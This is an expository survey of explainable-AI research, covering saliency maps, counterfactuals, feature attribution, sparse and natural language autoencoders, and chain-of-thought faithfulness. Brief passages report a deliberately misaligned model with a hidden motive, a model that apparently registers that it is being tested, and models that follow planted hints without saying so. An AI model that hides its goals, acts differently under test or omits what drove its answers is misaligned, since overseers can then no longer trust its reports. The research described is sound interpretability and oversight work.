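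Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether several kinds of heat map depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Simple gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that works from one of the network's late layers. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

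A third group was harder to judge by eye. With a method called integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many of the model's layers, but the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. An engineer who looked only at the outline would have thought the explanation was still sound.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

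*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the first test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed. The original test is still good evidence that a convincing picture proves little, but it is weaker evidence against any particular method. A method that passes may still be unfaithful, since its maps can change with the network and still highlight the wrong things.

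A more direct test is to remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the results depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. For example, if a black square replaces some tissue, the output may change because the scan no longer looks like anything in the training data.

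### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a different input that would have produced a different output. In the example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. Such an explanation fits Miller's finding because it includes a foil, and it is close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested might be enough for the Austrian phone customer.

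The software searches for the smallest change that crosses the line between refusal and approval. The small loan model with weights of 0.6 on income and −0.9 on debt shows how this works. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and debts of $40,000 gets a score of 3.0 − 3.6 = −0.6, which means a 35% chance of repayment. If the bank approves at 50%, the score has to reach zero, and there are many ways to get there:

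| Change | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Earn more | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Owe less | $50,000 | $33,333 |
| Smallest combined change | $53,077 | $35,385 |

All three are true. The third is the smallest change if a dollar of income counts the same as a dollar of debt, but an applicant who can't get a raise would find the second more useful. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* therefore suggests that several different counterfactuals may often help more than the single closest one.

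A counterfactual is a true statement about one other input, but applicants tend to read it as a promise. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would have needed $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be fine and that being two years older makes no difference. With the weighted sum of income and debt, a further change in the right direction always helps. With a more complicated model, either assumption can be false, and she can't tell which kind of model the bank uses. The bank may also have updated its model before she reapplies.

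Günther and colleagues propose that the bank state these limits. In their example, based on German credit records, the model rejects an applicant and the explanation advises saving 100 marks. An accompanying card says that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the decision. Most people wouldn't expect the warning about the checking account, which is a good reason to include it.

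A counterfactual can also divert someone from a complaint. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) points out that counterfactuals leave out most of the relevant conditions and can hide unfair bias. A bank could truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, without mentioning that it would have approved a man with her current income. She would need this second counterfactual to challenge the decision, but the bank has little reason to offer it.

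### Similar cases and influential cases

Software can show past cases instead of scoring features. A doctor might see three earlier scans that resemble the new one, along with their diagnoses. The software typically finds them by comparing the network's representation of the new scan with its representation of every stored scan and picking the three closest.

This shows which cases have similar internal numbers. The doctor may well believe that the model reached its answer because of those cases, or that it would give all of them the same answer. The loan model that had one number for heavy debts and another for a settled address shows why this can be wrong. Its risk score was twice the first number, and it ignored the second:

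| Applicant | Debts | Stability | Distance from new applicant | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Past applicant A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Past applicant B | 5 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The software would show B as the closer match, although the model gives A the same score as the new applicant and B a much higher one.

Influence functions instead identify the training examples that most affected an output, by estimating what the model would have given if it had never trained on a particular example. With only the first two borrowers in the account of training, we can calculate this exactly. After training on both, the model gave the borrower who repaid a 42% chance of repayment. Without the loan that defaulted, it would have given 74%. The defaulted loan was therefore very influential, although a search for similar cases wouldn't find it, because that borrower had half the income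 and more than twice the debt.

Influence functions are most useful for repairing training data. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2017 study that used them to find mislabelled training examples, and a 2025 robotics study that used them to pick out harmful demonstrations. The robots in the later study achieved the best results to date with 33% of the original data. An example may be influential precisely because its label is wrong, so a reader who treats influential examples as good precedents could be misled.

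### How far feature scores can be trusted

Many people use feature scores to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can't guarantee a better answer than random guessing. The theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, and if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

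An applicant can't tell from income's score whether a raise would help, even when income is the model's only feature. The score must then equal the applicant's output minus the average output. Suppose the output is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, so income scores +0.2. Two models can both produce these numbers even if the output rises with income around this applicant in one and falls in the other, because their outputs for people with much higher or lower incomes can differ enough to make both averages 0.4.

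In the general theorem, a reader uses the scores to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling:

```
(chance of being right if the first is true)
  + (chance of being right if the second is true)  ≤  1
```

Each chance is for the least favourable model with that behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce models that misleading, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the scores against what happened when they changed a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image results count less against the methods, because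 the test covered one pixel at a time and few people use a heat map to learn about a single pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model. In the example of income and job length, one run with job length hidden gives 0.5, the value that the reader of the SHAP values got wrong. Harder questions take more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a watermark ten pixels in size. The test would detect a response more than 90% of the time without any false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. A bank can easily do this, but a refused applicant usually can't run the bank's model at all.

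More recent theoretical results are similar for other kinds of explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that gradients and counterfactuals reveal nothing dependable about a model if the reader knows only that its output changes smoothly. Counterfactuals become informative when there is a limit on how fast the output can change. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful explanations for every input only if it is already simple.

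Scoring features in groups partly solves this problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed in those cases. In the loan example, a single score of 0.7 for income and job length together would be exactly right, since removing both lowers the model's output by that amount, to 0.2. This score would give the applicant less detail than separate scores, but it would not be false.

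Tests on trained models suggest that feature scores often contain some information, though how much can vary greatly between datasets, even for the same method. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation that is about zero for random scores. SHAP reached 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality, which use 11 correlated chemical measurements.

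*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then changed those features and measured the effects. The scores were weakly related to the size of the effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in the two set-ups, and had no reliable relation to their direction. An engineer could use such scores to decide which features to examine first, but would have to run the experiment to learn whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

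These results fit Jacovi and Goldberg's view that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than ask whether it is faithful or not. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and someone can always find a counterexample. Günther and colleagues' cards measure how faithful a single explanation is. For the heart-disease model, a card shows the range within which the prediction could change as age changes, and a very wide range is a sign that the doctor should ignore the plot.

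### Models simple enough to read

In 2018 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg summarise her case as being that such models should give more faithful explanations by design. A readable model is its own explanation, so there is no separate account that could differ from it. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP for complex models, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

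With the small model of income and debt, for example, an employee can work out every counterfactual in the table above without special software. The impossibility results strengthen Rudin's case. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, so feature scores are most dependable for the models that are easiest to understand without them.

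Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Attention is a component of language models that assigns weights to the words in a text, and many researchers took it to be a built-in explanation of the output. Later studies cast doubt on whether the weights faithfully reflected how the model produced that output.

A model with a simple form can still be hard for people to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can follow it, even if every weight is visible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, also questions the common assumption that linear models are readable and deep networks are not. For example, Burrell's spam filter was linear, but its weight for "Nigeria" still surprised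 people.

A readable model can also lead people to believe, wrongly, that its weights describe the world. The weight of −0.9 on debt means that the model lowers an applicant's score for each $10,000 owed. Paying off $10,000 wouldn't necessarily make that person more likely to repay a new loan, since people with large debts may differ from others in ways the bank never recorded.

The strongest practical objection is that readable models may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and interpretability, because complex models often do best on large datasets. A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model by training both kinds on the same records and comparing their errors. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument is very strong, because the bank gives up little accuracy and avoids the misreadings that come from a separate explanation.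 The argument is much weaker for a hospital that wants software to read scans. A weighted sum of a million pixels would be as simple in form as the loan model, but no radiologist could make sense of its weights, and it would probably miss most tumours.

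## Attempts to describe a model's workings in words

A heat map shows a radiologist which part of an image a network responded to, but not which feature in that part caused the response. Orgad and colleagues call translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck. Researchers have tried to match a model's internal numbers to existing words, to teach people concepts they lack or coin words for those concepts, and to have the model generate descriptions of its own workings.

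### Looking for a concept people already have

A concept vector is a direction in a network's in-between numbers that corresponds to a human concept. Google researchers introduced the best-known way of using such directions in 2018. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an engineer would:

1. Collect some pictures with stripes and some random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the in-between numbers at one stage.
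3. Fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets of numbers. The direction in which it separates them is the concept vector.
4. Shift the numbers for pictures of zebras slightly in that direction and see whether the network's score for "zebra" rises.

The rotated loan model shows why the last step matters. Neither of its numbers, a and b, measured debt, but engineers with a set of applicants whose debts they know would find that heavier debts raise a and lower b by the same amount. One step in that direction raises the risk score by 2. They could find a direction for stability in the same way, since a and b both rise for applicants who have been at their address for longer. A step in that direction doesn't change the score. The model represents how settled an applicant is but doesn't use it to calculate the score, and engineers who stopped at the third step would probably think that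 both concepts affected the result.

Engineers can find only the concepts they think of and have examples for. The examples can also mislead them. If most of the striped pictures show animals outdoors, the vector may partly stand for "outdoors".

### Labels for features nobody chose

Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts to start from. They are meant to undo superposition, as in the earlier example where two units stored three email topics. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that turns the two unit values, x, into a longer list of numbers called features, f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

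```
features:      f  = ReLU(W1 · x + b1)
rebuilt units: x' = W2 · f + b2
loss = (squared distance between x and x') + λ × (sum of the features)
```

The second part of the loss penalizes having many features on at once, so the lowest-loss way to describe an email about football is to have one feature on for football and all the others at zero. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that the usual number of features for language models is 16,384 to 262,144, with typically less than 1% of them on for any given input.

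There are far too many features for people to work out by hand what each one stands for. Researchers therefore give a language model passages that turn a feature on and ask it for a short description. If the passages contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the description should be something like "mathematics". A second language model uses the description to predict which new passages will turn the feature on, and the description's score depends on how often those predictions are right. In *C²R* (2026), the first model was given 15 samples for each feature and the second made predictions about 15 others. The second model's judgments matched people's 97.3% of the time.

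A good score means the label predicts when a feature comes on. To learn what the feature does, researchers have to change it and watch the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment that is probably the best success of this approach. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas came on before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If a label had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed as the researchers expected.

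The features in that experiment came from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates part of the model's computation. But the researchers measured the effect on the original model, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the imitation. The main drawback is that each prompt took a great deal of human work.

### How a good label can mislead

*DECODE* asked three specialists to examine features from the language model Gemma 2. One compared a feature that came on for words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with another that came on only for "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", so an engineer who relied on its label and switched it off would leave "state" unaffected. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this problem because each label described its own feature faithfully.

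Many features can also share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave "plural nouns" to 101 features across 18 layers of two models. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves as much uncertainty about which feature it is as a choice among seven equally likely features. The usual test doesn't detect this overlap, because "plural nouns" may predict well when each of the 101 features activates. McCann proposes a test with passages that activate one feature but not a similar one. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%, no better than guessing. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more, but did not test any.

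A more basic doubt is whether the features are the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders while keeping some of their parts at or near random starting values. The labels for these autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. The result doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because the restricted autoencoders could still learn something. In one version, each feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting position.

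The researchers also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

The three specialists in the *DECODE* study each made final judgments by hand on only about 100 of the 16,384 features, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. By this method, between 45% and 51% of the features had good explanations, but these percentages are rough because the classifier was often unreliable. The most common fault the specialists found was a feature that activated on passages with nothing in common, so no label would be right for it.

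Adding more features to a sparse autoencoder doesn't necessarily make them easier to interpret. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features from image models with concepts that people had marked in the pictures, and checked the matches with pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute. Larger autoencoders could do worse on this check, and those of moderate size gave the most interpretable features.

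Changing a model's internal numbers can produce the predicted answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2024 result in which such a change worked through a route that had been inactive beforehand. Conversely, if a model has two routes to an answer, switching off a feature it does use may leave the answer unchanged.

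This matters less to someone who only wants to control the model, but other tools are often better for that. In one comparison in the survey, researchers tried to make a model answer in a chosen language. A simple kind of concept vector, calculated from differences between average internal numbers, scored 84.5, while the same calculation on a sparse autoencoder's features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, provided that someone then checks the results.

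### Sentences instead of labels

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of a language model. The first receives the model's internal numbers at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

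This reward alone wouldn't keep the descriptions readable, so the researchers first trained the copies on summaries Claude had written, then penalised the first copy for moving too far from that style. The rebuilt numbers eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The method helped Anthropic solve a problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a message written entirely in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an automated auditor looked for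 the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them.

The descriptions often contain invented details. One description for a poem about a rabbit quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in a text. In their Claude models, the rate of false claims was substantial but stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that in several open models the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour during training but contained more unsupported details. A different training method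 kept most of the benefit and limited the growth in errors.

Šekrst and Geld's more fundamental objection is that a description can identify the numbers well enough to rebuild them without explaining them, as a number plate identifies a car without explaining how it works. Two of Fraser-Taliente's results partly answer this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt numbers only slightly less accurate, so the second copy must rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The researchers also edited a description of a planned rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making other changes to match. They rebuilt the numbers from both the original and the edited description, then shifted the model's internal numbers by the difference. About half the time, the model ended its line with a rhyme that fitted the edit.

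These results show that the descriptions contain information that matters to the output, but they don't show that every description is correct. For 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that tracked only the benchmark's format would produce the same pattern. An auditor who reads that the model "believes" it is being tested can't tell from the description alone whether it does or whether its internal state only tracks the format.

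### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Existing words won't help much if a model uses a concept that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in the program that taught itself chess. They used concept vectors but started from AlphaZero's move choices instead of a human idea. They kept only concepts that seemed new compared with human play and that another program could learn from examples.

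Four grandmasters first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and tried some new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues, who say that each of the four had won a world championship title, think the choice of learners mattered. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best when a task is just beyond what they can do alone. By that reasoning, a concept that a world champion is ready to learn may be far too hard for other people.

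The grandmasters learned from examples, without a definition or a name for what they were learning. They found AlphaZero's move more often afterward, which is good evidence that they could use something they had not used before. It doesn't prove they had the same concept as the program, and with only four players it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice.

### New words for machine concepts

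Hewitt and colleagues want to name such concepts. In the paper where they warned about the "sentiment neuron", they treat understanding AI as a problem of communication between two groups with different concepts. People usually solve this problem by developing shared words. Chess players, for example, say "fork" or "pin" instead of describing the position each time. A good word also has to be general enough to use often, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and specific enough to be informative, unlike "thing".

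They reply to four objections. One is that models' concepts will come to match people's as models grow, which they reject for the reasons described earlier. Another is that existing words are enough. They agree that a long description may be possible for any concept, but think communication would suffer without a short name. People who had no word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They concede a good deal here, because if a long description is possible, existing words can explain the concept, and the new word is an abbreviation that people still have to be taught.

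A third objection is that a complete map of a model's parts would explain everything. Hewitt and colleagues answer that such maps don't scale well to larger models, and that biologists have mapped all the connections in a worm's nervous system without meaningfully understanding it. The last objection is that the most exact account is always the best one. They ask where the demand for exactness would stop, since a model runs on silicon, which is made of atoms, and nobody studies machine intelligence at that level. These are good arguments for describing models in general terms, but they don't show that the terms have to be new.

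Later in 2025, the same three researchers and a colleague tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They gave the model a new word by adding a new list of numbers to its vocabulary. They then wrote training examples in which a user asks a question and adds "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and the reply has a chosen quality, such as being one sentence long. Training changed only the numbers for the new word. Afterwards, the word made the model give that kind of answer to questions it hadn't seen in training.

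The researchers then asked the model what the word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For a word trained on wrong answers, one reply was that they lacked "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such definitions, the researchers put them into the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. The longer definitions came from a questionnaire that Gemma answered and a stronger model summarised. In these results, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples:

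| Quality of the answers | New word | Longer definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven qualities | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an informal trial, Gemma's odder synonyms for the one-sentence word included "lack". When the researchers asked the original model for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

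"Lack" doesn't mean "brief" in English, so a user who relied on its ordinary meaning would probably not predict the effect. But the researchers don't report testing how people would respond to a request for "a lack answer", and some might guess that it should lack detail. Google made both models, so the result is little evidence of whether other companies' models share the association.

The test of definitions has a weakness similar to that of the rebuilding test for natural language autoencoders. The longer definition for wrong answers included an instruction to give a random word or a string of characters. That produces wrong answers, and the definition scored 127%, but a person who read it might not realise that the word had simply meant "wrong".

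In most of these experiments, the researchers also knew the concept beforehand because they had chosen the examples. In the most interesting exception, the new word stood for answers that a Gemini model scores as more probable than a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this quality and would find it hard to recognise. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when prompted with five examples. The researchers could therefore ask for the quality more reliably, but they couldn't learn from the word what those answers have in common.

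### Asking for the model's reasons

Most chatbot users who want to know why they got an answer ask the chatbot. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, by planting a hint. For example, they might add to a multiple-choice question that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model then switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and a full account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

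In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on who or what judges the reasoning.

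People who read only a model's final answer learn much less about what influenced it than people who also read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning and the final answers of the same 12 models. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint and its final answer did not. The rate was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reasoning had mentioned hints most often in Young's study.

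Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does say, because any account in words has to leave out most of what happens in a network. They took cases in which small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced them even though it was incomplete. They also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra samples made little difference.

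This is a good reason not to call every omission a false explanation. But users normally read one response rather than 16. If they don't know that the professor's opinion determined the answer, they are missing the most important fact about it.

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions and explanations, for example about whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation put right, after subtracting any new errors:

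```
score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

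Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would again let the car continue.

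The study doesn't show how much the explanations would help people, because language models made the predictions. People may judge explanations by features unrelated to accuracy. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to express how sure the model was, people's confidence came closer to the model's real accuracy. Developers who ask for longer explanations may therefore make users trust wrong answers more.

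### A model that teaches its user

A single explanation also can't adjust to how much each reader already knows. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models should explain themselves through conversation, as a good teacher would. The model would work out what the user knows and where they are confused, update that assessment as they talk, and offer help without waiting for the right question. The user would in turn develop a more accurate mental model of the system.

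One paper describes a hypothetical chess program that talks to its student. The program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and choose the next puzzle accordingly. In another example, researchers question a model while they change its internal numbers, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to give answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. The paper proposes both ideas for research and reports no experiments on them.

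Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model, and recommend inspecting a model's internals when it may be deceptive and the stakes are high. Miller found that people fit their explanations to what they think the listener already believes. Even a cooperative model that learned to do this well with its users might give very plausible explanations that were no more faithful than before.

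It would also be hard to measure whether the conversations worked. Researchers can test an ordinary explanation by showing it to many people, but in a conversation each person's replies change what the model says next, so each person receives a different explanation. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". It makes experiments hard to repeat, and it makes it hard to tell what effect changing one part of the method has. The team suggests using language models to play the user in some tests, and measuring practical results such as whether developers find faults faster.

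Using models to simulate users could make an explanation look clearer than it is. Gemma and Gemini both gave shorter answers when asked for "a lack answer", and a test with models alone would not have shown that the word "lack" might puzzle people. Practical results are more convincing, but a developer who follows good advice can fix a fault faster without understanding the model any better. Researchers could test understanding more directly by asking people, after the conversation, to predict the model's outputs on new cases, using the same cases for everyone however differently the conversations had gone.

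## Whether explanations improve people's mental models

For well over a decade, researchers have given people explanations of machine-learning systems, mostly the same explanation for every reader, and tested what they learned. These experiments show that an explanation can make people better at predicting what a system will do, or only more confident that they can, and that neither effect guarantees better decisions.

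### Teaching people how a recommender works

Ordinary teaching produced one of the clearer successes. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people, only one of whom knew any computer science, used a music recommender for five days. They could steer it by rating songs or by giving it instructions, such as to avoid music from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, including how it determined that two artists were similar.

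Participants then answered six questions about which action would best produce a given result, such as more music by artists like the Beatles. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on the first day and was still ahead on the fifth. Neither group's average score changed much in between, so using the recommender taught people little about how it worked. But it did make the group without the extra lesson more confident, raising their average rating of their own understanding from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the other group's 5.3.

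The extra lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with their playlists. Those whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but improvement in scores accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. A researcher gave the lesson in person, with demonstrations, which few companies would do for their users.

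In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used printed sheets instead of a teacher to explain a song recommender. The sheets varied in how much of the system they covered and in how truthful they were, which is close to what this literature now calls faithfulness. The recommender chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The most truthful sheets showed a sample of these trees, while the least truthful replaced them all with a single test on one feature. The most complete sheets included a diagram of the whole process.

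Three of the four people who understood the recommender best had explanation sheets that were both truthful and complete. People with truthful but incomplete sheets were among those who understood it worst, and they often reread the complicated page about each song and looked at little else. The three lowest trust ratings came from people with complete but oversimplified sheets. One of them was rightly suspicious because the explanation kept mentioning loudness for no reason they could see.

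The study had only 17 participants, four or five for each version, so it is weak evidence for any particular mix. Its most worrying result was that every participant believed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although one of the sheets listed everything the recommender did use.

A complete explanation can also be too much to take in at once. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a more recent experiment, tested descriptions of a system's training data. People who got all the details at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who got a summary. Those who could open the details step by step took in much more, and reported about as much mental effort as the summary readers. People still preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable to use.

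### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured simulatability directly. (This is a different Bansal from the one who devised the game with Marvin.) They tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

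In one test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions for the new cases. In the other test, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted its output after some of the words or details had changed. The model was wrong on half the cases, so a student who always gave the correct answer to the case, instead of predicting the model's answer, would score 50%.

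Before seeing explanations, students answered correctly about 71% of the time on the income records and 63% on the reviews. The table shows how many percentage points each method added. The last two columns group the same responses by test instead of by subject.

| Method | What it shows | Income records | Film reviews | New cases | Changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few features | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
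| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that reverse the output | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | All four together | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 results were statistically significant at the 5% level (LIME on income records and prototypes on changed cases), and chance alone would produce one on average. No group took the tests twice without explanations, so some of the gains may come from repeating the tests. But the margins of error were around nine points, so several of the methods could have a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

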